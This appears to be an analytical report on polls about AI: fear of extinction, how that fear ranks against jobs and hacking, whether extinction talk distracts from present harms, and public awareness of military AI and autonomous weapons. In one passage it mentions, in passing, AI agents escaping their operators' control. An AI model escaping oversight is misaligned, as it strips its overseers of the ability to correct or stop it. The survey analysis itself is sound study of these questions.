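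France doesn't fit this division. It belongs with the English-speaking countries on the risk of destruction, but Dessewffy reports that it is one of five European countries where 41 to 45 per cent gave neutral or "don't know" answers about the merits of AI. Perhaps many French people see AI as useful now and dangerous later. Or perhaps people with no settled opinion chose "moderate" because it was in the middle. A breakdown of France's answers by strength would help to decide, since the moderate group should be unusually large if the second explanation is right.

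Support for a pause varied less. The share who agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted development to continue for its benefits. The margin of error for comparing two countries is about three points, so the six-point difference between Germany and Britain exceeds it, but the three-point difference between Germany and the United States does not clearly do so.

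### Is the worry empty?

Some people doubt that any of these percentages measure opinions. They note that few people mention extinction when a pollster leaves the subject open. They infer that people who don't raise the danger themselves had no view of it before the interview and made one up to answer the question, and that such a view has no effect on how anyone votes or behaves. On this argument, a figure such as 73 per cent reflects the questionnaire rather than real worry.

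Few people raised the danger in late 2022. That is much less true now that a third of the Observatory's respondents name AI as a possible cause of extinction, but it still holds when the question is about AI in general.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that people made up a worry because they didn't mention it. People asked what bothers them about their town may complain about parking and not mention an old dam upstream, even though they may well have worried about it for years. Answers that changed direction with each new wording would be better evidence of invention, but answers about the speed of AI development don't change in this way.

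| Poll | Question | Wants AI to slow or pause | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Is slowing AI development good or bad? | 55% good | 13% bad |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause | 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four speeds should companies choose? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | |
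| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |

The answers lean the same way in every row. In an April 2023 experiment, YouGov worded a question about a proposed pause in three different ways, and support stayed between 58 and 61 per cent. The size of the majority depends on the options offered, however. Thirty per cent chose a stop when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, while 48 per cent backed a pause when Public First offered only a pause or continued development. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. People can also want a slowdown without fearing extinction, because worry about jobs is reason enough. The evidence shows that people consistently lean towards caution, but it does not show that fear of extinction is the cause.

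Other results support the sceptics. In Yahoo's October 2025 poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. These add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both. A few may believe that AI could escape human control without surpassing human intelligence, but more probably many respondents agreed with each statement without considering the others. The 53 per cent who thought that AI would probably destroy humanity were responding to the same set of statements, so that figure may be inflated too.

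*AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a column on the American political news site Talking Points Memo, instead treats the answers to the Politico poll as a sign of how deeply people dislike AI. Dislike probably explains some of the answers, but people distinguish between disliking AI and expecting it to kill everyone. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, so at least 24 per cent of adults thought AI was bad for society without seeing a high risk of extinction. Conversely, 73 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about humanity's survival and 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 20 per cent worried about survival without expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives.

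Even if pollsters' results agree, that cannot fully settle the matter, because thousands of people could make up the same answer from the same source. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him, and said people relate to it. A direct test would be to ask the same people the same question twice, some months apart, and count how many change their answer. The polls above asked people only once, so they can't show this.

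The sceptics' best evidence is that the worry has almost no effect on which issues voters consider most important. In the survey that Jain reported, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25 per cent of all voters thought so and did not put AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked AI in the top two.

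The figures do not establish that these voters "don't care", as Jain's headline says. Voters can put the cost of living first because it affects them this month, or leave AI off the list because they doubt that any politician can do much about it. Theusch's main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Respondents also give firm answers when a question names a drawback of caution. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. In several of Politico's countries, majorities accepted that their country might fall behind if that meant a safer approach. Both drawbacks are remote, since nobody was asked to give up a pay rise or a useful app.

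There is less evidence about what moves people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which might mobilise them. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between existential risk and their own lives. Any of these could keep people from acting on a worry they have.

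## How long-term risks rank beside everyday concerns

People can worry about every problem on a list, so their worry doesn't necessarily show which one they would put first. Surveys often measure worry but present the results as if they showed priorities.

In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction. The poll also asked about everyday concerns, and The Pulse of NH reports the share who saw a high risk of each.

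| Possible consequence | Saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Respondents rated the five dangers separately, so the order of the list doesn't show which one they would put first. The five shares add up to 287 per cent, which means the average American saw a high risk of nearly three of the five. Someone who saw a high risk of all five is counted in every row, and might well choose extinction if the government could deal with only one. The figures do show that at least 40 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of hacking and a lower risk of extinction (73 − 33). The third of the public that saw a high risk of extinction is still a large share for so extreme an outcome. About as many people, 34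 per cent, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

Respondents have to decide for themselves whether "risk", like "concern", includes how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is. If most considered only likelihood, the table doesn't show which danger they think would do the most damage.

### Autonomous weapons on a 2018 list

None of the five dangers in the table concerns war, but an older survey did cover autonomous weapons. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe polled 2,000 American adults about thirteen problems that AI might cause, and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully. Respondents rated data privacy, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons among the most important. Each person rated only five of the thirteen problems, chosen at random, which kept the questionnaire short but meant that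 each problem received only about 770 ratings.

Zhang and Dafoe also included AI in a much wider list of global risks, where it ranked low. Autonomous weapons could rank near the top of the list of AI problems while AI ranked near the bottom of the wider list because the two lists had different items. A respondent may think autonomous weapons matter more than biased hiring software, and still think both matter less than terrorism. The survey is now eight years old and predates ChatGPT, so its design is more useful than its figures.

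### Ranking by likelihood, impact or both

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked separately how likely people think a harm is and how bad it would be. In October 2023, 396 US registered voters and 118 AI researchers rated 18 risks, from loss of privacy to human extinction. For each risk, they moved one slider to show the likelihood of the event in the next decade or two, from 0 to 100 per cent, and another to show its impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

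Voters and researchers rated existential risks (human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and an AI taking over the world's governments) as much less likely than economic or ethical risks, but much higher in impact. The model coefficients for these differences were −1.489 for likelihood and 0.958 for impact. If these are in log odds, as is usual for models of this type, they multiply the odds by about 0.23 (e^−1.489) for likelihood and about 2.6 (e^0.958) for impact.

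Suppose the other risks scored 60 out of 100 on both the likelihood and impact sliders, which is odds of 1.5 (60 to 40). Multiplying those odds by 0.23 gives 0.34, or a likelihood of about 25 per cent for the existential risks. Multiplying them by 2.6 gives 3.9, or an impact of about 80. Likelihood times impact is then 36 for the other risks (0.60 × 60) and 20 for the existential ones (0.25 × 80). With these starting values, the existential risks rank first on impact but last on likelihood and on the product of the two.

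The order of individual risks can change even more. For example, Ruth, the invented respondent from the first section, might fill in the sliders for four of the risks.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact (0 to 100) | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Disrupted job market | 70% | 65 | 45.5 |
| Terrorist attack with an AI-designed germ | 30% | 90 | 27 |
| Human extinction | 10% | 100 | 10 |

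Ruth's top concern is privacy if a newspaper ranks her answers by likelihood, extinction if it ranks them by impact, and jobs if it multiplies the two.

Another weakness of the product is that the impact slider stops at 100. By Ruth's scores, extinction is only twice as bad as a loss of privacy. If she counted deaths instead, a 10 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion people would be an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 30 per cent chance of a germ that kills a million would be an expected loss of 300,000. Extinction would then rank far above the others. People who want governments to put extinction first often reason this way. Their critics reply that any outcome so large will rank first unless its probability is almost zero, so the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. A survey with a bounded slider can't show which side respondents would take.

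The survey was also small for a national sample. Weighting the voters to resemble the electorate produced a design effect of 2.8, so their answers carry about as much information as a random sample of 141 voters would. The researchers may be less typical of their field, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 and about 1.5 per cent finished the questionnaire. However, the two groups ranked the broad types of risk in much the same order, although voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging. Ignorance of AI therefore probably doesn't explain why voters consider extinction less likely than other harms.

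Voters who thought a catastrophe was likely also tended to expect a global financial crash caused by AI, with a correlation above 0.5, while the researchers treated the two risks as more independent. Some voters' high estimates of extinction risk may reflect a general pessimism about AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all classes of risk, and that this effectively nullifies the debate over whether near or distant dangers should come first. The survey ratings are too weak to support this, because nobody in the survey had to give up protection against one danger to get protection against another, and the debate is about that choice.

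### AI beside the cost of living

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the November 2026 midterms. The economy came first, with 84 per cent calling it very important, compared with 68 per cent for healthcare. AI came eleventh with 44 per cent, slightly ahead of climate policy and probably within the margin of error of gun policy and abortion.

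Pew let voters call any number of issues very important. The shares for the 16 issues add up to 823 per cent, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. Polls that limit how many issues people can choose give much lower figures for AI. In a July 2026 poll by Echelon Insights, published by the American news outlet Puck (2026), voters named the two biggest issues facing the country. AI was one of the two for 4 per cent, against 45 per cent for the cost of living and 13 per cent for healthcare. Jain reports that 6 per cent put AI in their top two in an early summer poll by the magazine The Argument.

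The gap between Pew's 44 per cent and Echelon's 4 per cent comes mostly from how the questions were formatted. Healthcare drops too, from 68 to 13 per cent, which is unlikely to mean that Americans care less about it. Pew also asked about the respondent's own vote and published its results after the alarming AI news of September, while Echelon asked about the country in July. A question that combined Pew's timing with Echelon's limit would show how much the news moved AI up the list.

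All of these figures cover AI in general, including lost jobs and new data centres. In July, 4 per cent chose AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, so the share who would choose extinction by AI can't be higher and was probably much smaller. AI also ranks below other risks when the question is about extinction. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 16 per cent picked robots or AI as a likely cause, compared with 34 per cent for climate change and 26 per cent for a pandemic.

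There is less evidence from outside the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on that survey, reports that the public considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This ranking may slightly understate concern about AI, because one reason people worry about AI is that it might cause unemployment. A respondent who fears losing her job to a chatbot has to decide whether to count that as a concern about jobs or about AI, and most lists of issues don't specify which.

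In a slide deck from early 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-aligned polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. The gain may be less dramatic than it sounds, because an issue near the bottom has plenty of room to rise. Jain compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion nationally. He argues that earlier polls had found overturning Roe unpopular but hadn't shown how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI follows the same course, today's rankings would do little to predict where it would stand after a disaster.

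Voters have firm views on AI where it already affects their surroundings. In a Pew Research Center survey, 61 per cent said they dislike it when a political leader supports building data centres in their area, and 8 per cent said they like it. The risk of extinction has no comparable local site for residents to object to.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the talk of extinction is itself a problem. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American to focus on the real harms of AI over "end-of-humanity hype", and an editorial in the journal Nature made a similar appeal. Critics add that the focus on hypothetical future systems suits technology companies, which would rather discuss those than the products they sell now. The argument has three steps:

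1. Talk of extinction makes people more concerned about extinction.
2. That concern displaces concern about present harms, such as biased software, false information and lost jobs.
3. When people are less concerned about present harms, governments and companies do less to prevent them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claims about concern in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, the samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

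Each experiment used the same design. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in sensationalism. Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

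The table gives the average change in rating among people who read the extinction headlines.

| What respondents rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

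An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests several would look significant by chance alone, so they required stronger evidence for each.

The evidence supports the claim that extinction stories make people more concerned about extinction. Concern rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, the same average change as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one step. That is a modest change, but readers saw only five headlines, and many in the control group had presumably read such stories before 2024. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale for capability in Study 3, the rise of 0.31 was no longer significant after the correction.

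The only evidence for displacement is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Study 3, designed partly to repeat the test with more people, found a small rise instead. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so the true effect in that study probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. The studies also differed in other ways. Half of the Study 2 sample was British, and respondents in Study 2 rated one statement about each type of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 rated several. Even so, Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger. In Study 1, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of displacement.

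The experiments are better evidence about the public's concern, which is what the distraction argument is usually about, than about its priorities. Respondents rated each harm on its own scale, so someone alarmed by the headlines could raise every rating without taking points away from bias to give them to extinction. A ranking would show displacement more clearly. The first two studies included rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Still, extinction is already near the bottom of the rankings described earlier, so it is unlikely to be displacing other harms.

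The experiments did not test whether less public concern leads to less government action, and the critics may have the most reason to worry about this step. Legislative committees can hold only so many hearings, and newspapers have limited front-page space. Ministers could spend a year on extinction while voters remained just as concerned about scams, and surveys of the public would not detect this. To find out, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and bills before and after a wave of extinction news to see whether work on present harms shrank.

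Hoes and Gilardi measured people's reactions minutes after they read a few headlines in 2024, while Americans in September 2026 had weeks of warnings from the heads of AI companies. When ABC polled Americans that October, twice as many saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. No earlier poll used the same list of risks, so some concern about jobs could have faded, but fear of extinction clearly hadn't replaced it.

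In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 3, respondents rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally, whereas the American voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2023 rated existential risks far more damaging. The different scales may explain this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues labelled the top of theirs "catastrophic", which encourages people to reserve it for the end of civilisation, while Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact would be, a word that also fits losing a job. Respondents in both studies thought extinction less likely than present harms, so that part of the ranking doesn't depend on the label.

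### Extinction as a campaign message

Critics such as Bender and Hanna fear that talk of AI causing extinction holds the public's attention too well. Some campaigners who accept that AI could cause extinction object to such talk for the opposite reason. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors, argues that the subject barely holds the public's attention. Both could be right if the talk impresses ministers but does not interest voters.

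Trippenbach and one co-author work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI. The other co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They are campaigners studying what makes a campaign effective, and their employers' methods depend on the findings. This doesn't give them a reason to play down extinction, though, since they count it among the dangers that the rules should prevent.

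Trippenbach and his colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, or "salience", officials and lobbyists decide policy among themselves, and the technology industry has the stronger lobby. People who want rules therefore need voters to care. Extinction warnings have had prominent coverage since 2023, when AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Yet Google searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely rare, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news of suicides linked to chatbots.

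Search counts are weak evidence of worry, because people can fear something without searching for it on Google. They are better evidence of curiosity, and the contrast with the suicide stories is suggestive. The paper's message test, in which existential risk did worst, is more direct. But it measured only respondents' reactions to the messages, and a message that tests well may still not persuade anyone to attend a meeting.

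Trippenbach and his colleagues attribute the failure to the three obstacles mentioned earlier: the wish to avoid thinking about death, trouble grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any link to people's own lives. They explain the first with terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death cling to their existing beliefs. If so, a slogan that everyone will die would catch people's attention but drive them away. On the third obstacle, few people have been threatened by an AI, but parents can imagine a troubled child talking to a chatbot at night.

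The paper doesn't test these explanations on AI messages, and *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward counterexample. It showed the destruction of American towns and moved public opinion. Trippenbach and his colleagues answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because everyone knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions remembered cities burning in the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it weakens their general claim about death. If viewers could face nuclear annihilation because they had something real to picture, then the obstacle is having nothing real to picture, and an incident could change that. The escape of OpenAI's agents, disclosed in the summer of 2026, may have begun to do so. The paper appeared earlier, in November 2025, when it was easier to defend its claim that concern about extinction was not clearly growing.

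Trippenbach and his colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, which they expect to create demand for rules that also guard against the gravest risks. They consider two groups, Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, especially receptive. The plan depends on those voters asking for such rules, but a parent worried about chatbots may want age limits, and a worker worried about automation may want protection for her trade. In the poll that Jain reported, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. They would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems that people fear. Those policies could help people who lose their work, but they wouldn't stop an AI system from escaping its operators' control.

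## How many people know about autonomous weapons and military AI

In September 2026 YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs, which researches American views on foreign policy, asked Americans how much they had heard about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran. Eight per cent had heard "a lot", according to the magazine Mother Jones. Its figures for "only a little" and "nothing at all" total more than 100 per cent, so at least one must be wrong, and only the 8 per cent figure is safe to use.

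Most people had heard little about software that helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A Pentagon official wrote in June that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had enabled US forces to fire at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in May that humans make the decisions and that AI makes no lethal ones. By his account, such software is military AI but not an autonomous weapon.

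### How low the figure is

About nine in ten Americans had heard at least a little about the strikes on Iran within two days of the first one, Lange reported in *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran* (2026). That figure includes everyone who had heard anything, whereas the 8 per cent includes only people who gave the strongest answer, so comparing the two exaggerates the difference in awareness.

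It is fairer to compare the 8 per cent with other shares who said "a lot". In February 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,976 adults, on behalf of a technology think tank, about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 12 per cent had heard a lot about the dispute and 56 per cent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all".

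| Subject | Poll | Had heard "a lot" |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 48% |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Morning Consult, February 2026 | 12% |
| The US military's use of AI in the war with Iran | Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, September 2026 | 8% |

The Morning Consult poll took place early in the dispute, before the Pentagon blacklisted the company, so more people have probably heard of the dispute since. The war, by contrast, had been in the news for months by September.

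Sampling error is probably too small to explain the low figure of 8 per cent. The Institute for Global Affairs' *War President* drew on an April survey of 1,000 voting-age Americans. If the September sample was about as large and behaved like a random one, chance would move the result by less than 2 points either way. Exaggeration is a bigger worry, as Ipsos found with its made-up politician. Some of the 8 per cent may have claimed to know more than they did, so the share who could describe what Maven does is probably even smaller.

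One likely reason is that the war produced much bigger news than the software used in it. The software did get some attention after a US missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, when much American coverage raised the question of whether Claude had picked the target. Jonathan Guyer, who co-wrote the survey, thinks people would be shocked to learn that intelligence officers use the same tools as students doing homework. Most Americans are familiar with AI itself, though, and YouGov (2026) found that in March 65 per cent said they had used it.

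Mother Jones compares the 8 per cent with Politico's finding that more than 60 per cent of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The comparison is unfair because the Politico poll asked people to judge a risk, while the Institute asked how much they had heard. Someone can call a risk moderate after hearing almost nothing about it. A fair comparison would require a poll that also asked how much people had heard about the extinction warnings.

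### What British surveys asked

Polls that measure knowledge of military AI seem to be rare. Only 29 of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed concern security, a category that includes surveillance as well as war, and most of the 251 cover Western and northern countries. Few people mentioned military uses in the large German survey of 2020 and 2021, but this is only indirect evidence because the survey asked about concern rather than knowledge.

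Britain has a more direct measure. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in November and December 2022. The sample came from a randomly recruited panel, and 252 people answered by telephone, many because they don't use the internet, a group that online panels miss. The survey covered 17 uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, and asked people whether they were aware of each one they were shown. To keep the questionnaire short, each person answered about either autonomous weapons or driverless cars, so roughly 2,000 people were asked about the weapons.

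The executive summary reports that 71 per cent were concerned about autonomous weapons, but not how many had heard of them. A UKAuthority news report also gives the 71 per cent, but its awareness figures cover only two other technologies: 93 per cent knew that phones use facial recognition to unlock, and 19 per cent knew that AI helps to assess claims for welfare benefits.

The institutes showed respondents a short description of each technology before asking whether they were aware of it. This helps people who know the technology by another name, such as "killer robots". It also makes people more likely to say yes, because many who read a clear description of a weapon that searches for targets by itself will feel that they must have come across it somewhere. The reported awareness is therefore bound to be higher than the share of people who could have explained the term beforehand.

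A second survey, in October and November 2024, could have shown whether awareness grew during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. But Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers only eight uses of AI, and autonomous weapons are not among them. Its figures do show what kind of technology people hear about:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it (UK, 2024) |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
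| Facial recognition in policing | 90% |
| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 61% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% |
| Assessing whether someone can repay a loan | 24% |
| Assessing who qualifies for welfare benefits | 18% |

Nearly all Britons had heard of driverless cars, though few had ridden in one. Few had heard of software that may decide whether they get a loan. Awareness evidently depends more on news coverage than on whether a technology affects people's lives. Autonomous weapons resemble driverless cars, since films have shown them for decades and campaigners have given them a memorable name, "killer robots". Software that ranks targets is more like the welfare system, because it scores people in an office and they never see it. If the comparison holds, far more people will have heard of killer robots than of systems like Maven, even though armies have used systems like Maven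 on a much larger scale. The 8 per cent figure fits this guess but can't confirm it, because it comes from another country and a differently worded question.

### What a "yes" might mean

If a pollster asks "Have you heard of autonomous weapons?" without describing them, five people could all say yes with five different machines in mind. Their answers can be sorted by whether the machine picks its target without a further human decision and whether it uses AI.

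| What the respondent has in mind | What picks the target | Autonomous weapon? | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landmine | A pressure plate that reacts to weight | Yes | No |
| A remotely piloted drone | The operator watching the camera feed | No | Not to pick the target |
| A missile-defence system in automatic mode | A computer that checks the speed and path of incoming objects | Yes | Not necessarily |
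| A drone that finds its own target | Software that compares camera images with a target profile | Yes | Usually |
| Software that proposes targets | An officer who chooses from its list | No | Yes |

Hardly anyone thinks of landmines when asked whether they have heard of autonomous weapons. Even a retired army engineer who spent years laying mines might answer no, because nobody called them autonomous weapons at the time. On a strict reading, landmines count, so nearly every adult is aware of autonomous weapons and the question is pointless.

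A respondent who thinks of a piloted drone will make the opposite mistake and wrongly say yes. Even people who follow the news closely may not know which kind of weapon they have seen. Footage of a drone following a tank that its operator has marked could look identical to footage of a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley.

Missile defence counts as autonomous because the crew doesn't decide whether to fire at each target. An incoming missile may leave too little time for someone to approve each shot, so the crew switches the system to automatic and it fires at whatever matches its rules, though the crew can switch it off again. Many people think of these systems as shields, and few would call them killer robots. But someone who has read about them knows of a real autonomous weapon, and probably knows more about the subject than someone who remembers a film about killer robots.

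Target-proposing software is the hardest of the five to classify. Lavender, an Israeli system, identified 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets in the first weeks of the war there, according to testimony to the US Congress quoted by Mother Jones. It stays outside the definition as long as an officer decides on each strike, but the officer may exercise little judgment. The US military says that AI helped it identify 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, so each target may have been reviewed for much longer than that. If one tired officer had approved them all, the system would have differed little from an autonomous weapon, even though a human had formally approved each target.

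The drone that finds its own target is the only machine in the table that combines autonomy with AI, and it is what campaigners usually mean by "autonomous weapons". Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 of 100 respondents say they know about autonomous weapons, but 45 of them are picturing piloted drones, 15 a robot from a film and 20 a weapon that fits the definition. The pollster would publish 80 per cent, although 20 per cent would be closer to what the figure is supposed to measure. She could not detect this misunderstanding from yes-or-no answers alone.

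Asking people how well they understand the subject doesn't reliably show what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of 5,154 American adults said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, respondents answered 48 per cent correctly on average, about what they would get by guessing. Pollsters could create a similar quiz by asking which of the five machines above choose their own targets. It would take a minute or two and reveal much more than another "have you heard of" question.

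### When the question explains the weapon

Most pollsters describe the weapon in the question so that everyone answers about roughly the same thing. Morning Consult, for example, asked how concerned people were about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement", and 54 per cent were very concerned. But this kind of question doesn't measure how much respondents knew beforehand. Someone who first heard of such weapons from the poll counts the same as someone who has followed the UN talks for years.

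Uninformed respondents also have only the survey's description to go on. "Without human involvement" suggests a machine that goes to war by itself, but under the Red Cross definition a person still activates the weapon. News reports can add to the confusion. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), on a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, refers to "autonomous AI weapons" in one sentence and "AI-enabled weapons" in another. A missile that uses AI to navigate would be AI-enabled even if an officer had chosen its target.

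In the same Gallup research, Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 per cent of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within two decades. This is weak evidence that people know autonomous weapons exist, because an AI attack could be a hacked power grid or a fake news campaign as well as a drone swarm.

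Slingshot Strategies told people that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, then asked how they felt about it. Support was the most common response, although answers to an abstract question about AI in war had been more sceptical. It is unknown how many people were hearing about the targeting for the first time. People will sometimes admit that they hadn't heard about a news story, as 13 per cent did in the same survey when interviewers described a scandal over sexualised images that Grok had created.

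People readily judge things they know little about, even in polls that measure knowledge. In Morning Consult's survey, 47 per cent said that penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 29 per cent said it was necessary for national security, so 76 per cent gave an opinion. Since 56 per cent had heard not much or nothing about the dispute, at least 32 per cent of adults (76 + 56 − 100) gave an opinion despite having heard little or nothing about it. Those opinions may be sincere, and may rest on a general view of the military or of technology companies. They would be easier to interpret if pollsters first asked what people had heard, then described the weapon, and published the answers of the informed and the uninformed separately.

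## What people think of autonomous weapons once they are described

Few people have heard much about military AI. Most will give an opinion once a pollster describes it, but that opinion depends heavily on the description. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries, 61 per cent of adults opposed weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In a newer survey of nine countries, respondents on average rated an automatic system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate.

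Researchers and campaigners disagree about why people oppose autonomous weapons. Some think people hold a moral conviction that a machine must never decide to kill a human being. Others think people expect the weapons to make mistakes or see no need for them, and would change their minds if the weapons proved accurate or an enemy had them first.

How firmly the public opposes autonomous weapons could matter in law. The Martens Clause, part of the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, forbids ways of fighting that go against the "dictates of public conscience". Supporters of a ban cite public opposition as evidence that autonomous weapons break this rule, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. A firm conviction could plausibly count as public conscience, but an objection that fades as the software improves would be a much weaker basis for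 a permanent ban.

A plain question about support can't separate the two. The three invented people below all oppose autonomous weapons.

| Person | Reason for opposing | Accepts one that hits fewer civilians than a pilot would? | Accepts one if a rival army has them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | No machine should kill a person | No | No |
| Ben | The software makes too many mistakes | Yes | No |
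| Carla | Her country shouldn't start an arms race | No | Yes |

Only Amina's opposition is a moral conviction of the kind campaigners describe. To find out how many people resemble her, researchers have to vary the circumstances and see whose answers change.

### The Stop Killer Robots polls

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against these weapons, has commissioned the best-known polls on them. Ipsos asked adults in many countries the same question in January 2017, late 2018 and the winter of 2020 to 2021. It told them that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike present-day drones, for which humans choose the targets. It then asked how they felt about the use of these autonomous weapons in war.

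In the third wave of an Ipsos survey, 61 per cent of 20,505 people opposed fully autonomous weapons, 21 per cent supported them and 17 per cent were unsure, according to *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Opposition was 56 per cent in 2017 and 61 per cent in 2018. In the third wave, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country surveyed except India, where 56 per cent were in favour. Opposition was highest in Sweden (76 per cent), Turkey (73) and Hungary (70).

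The question helpfully distinguishes autonomous weapons from piloted drones, since people often confuse the two. But mentioning a UN review of "moral implications" may suggest to respondents that something is wrong with the weapons. Ipsos also did not specify who the enemy was, how often the weapon made mistakes or what the alternative was, so each respondent had to imagine the circumstances.

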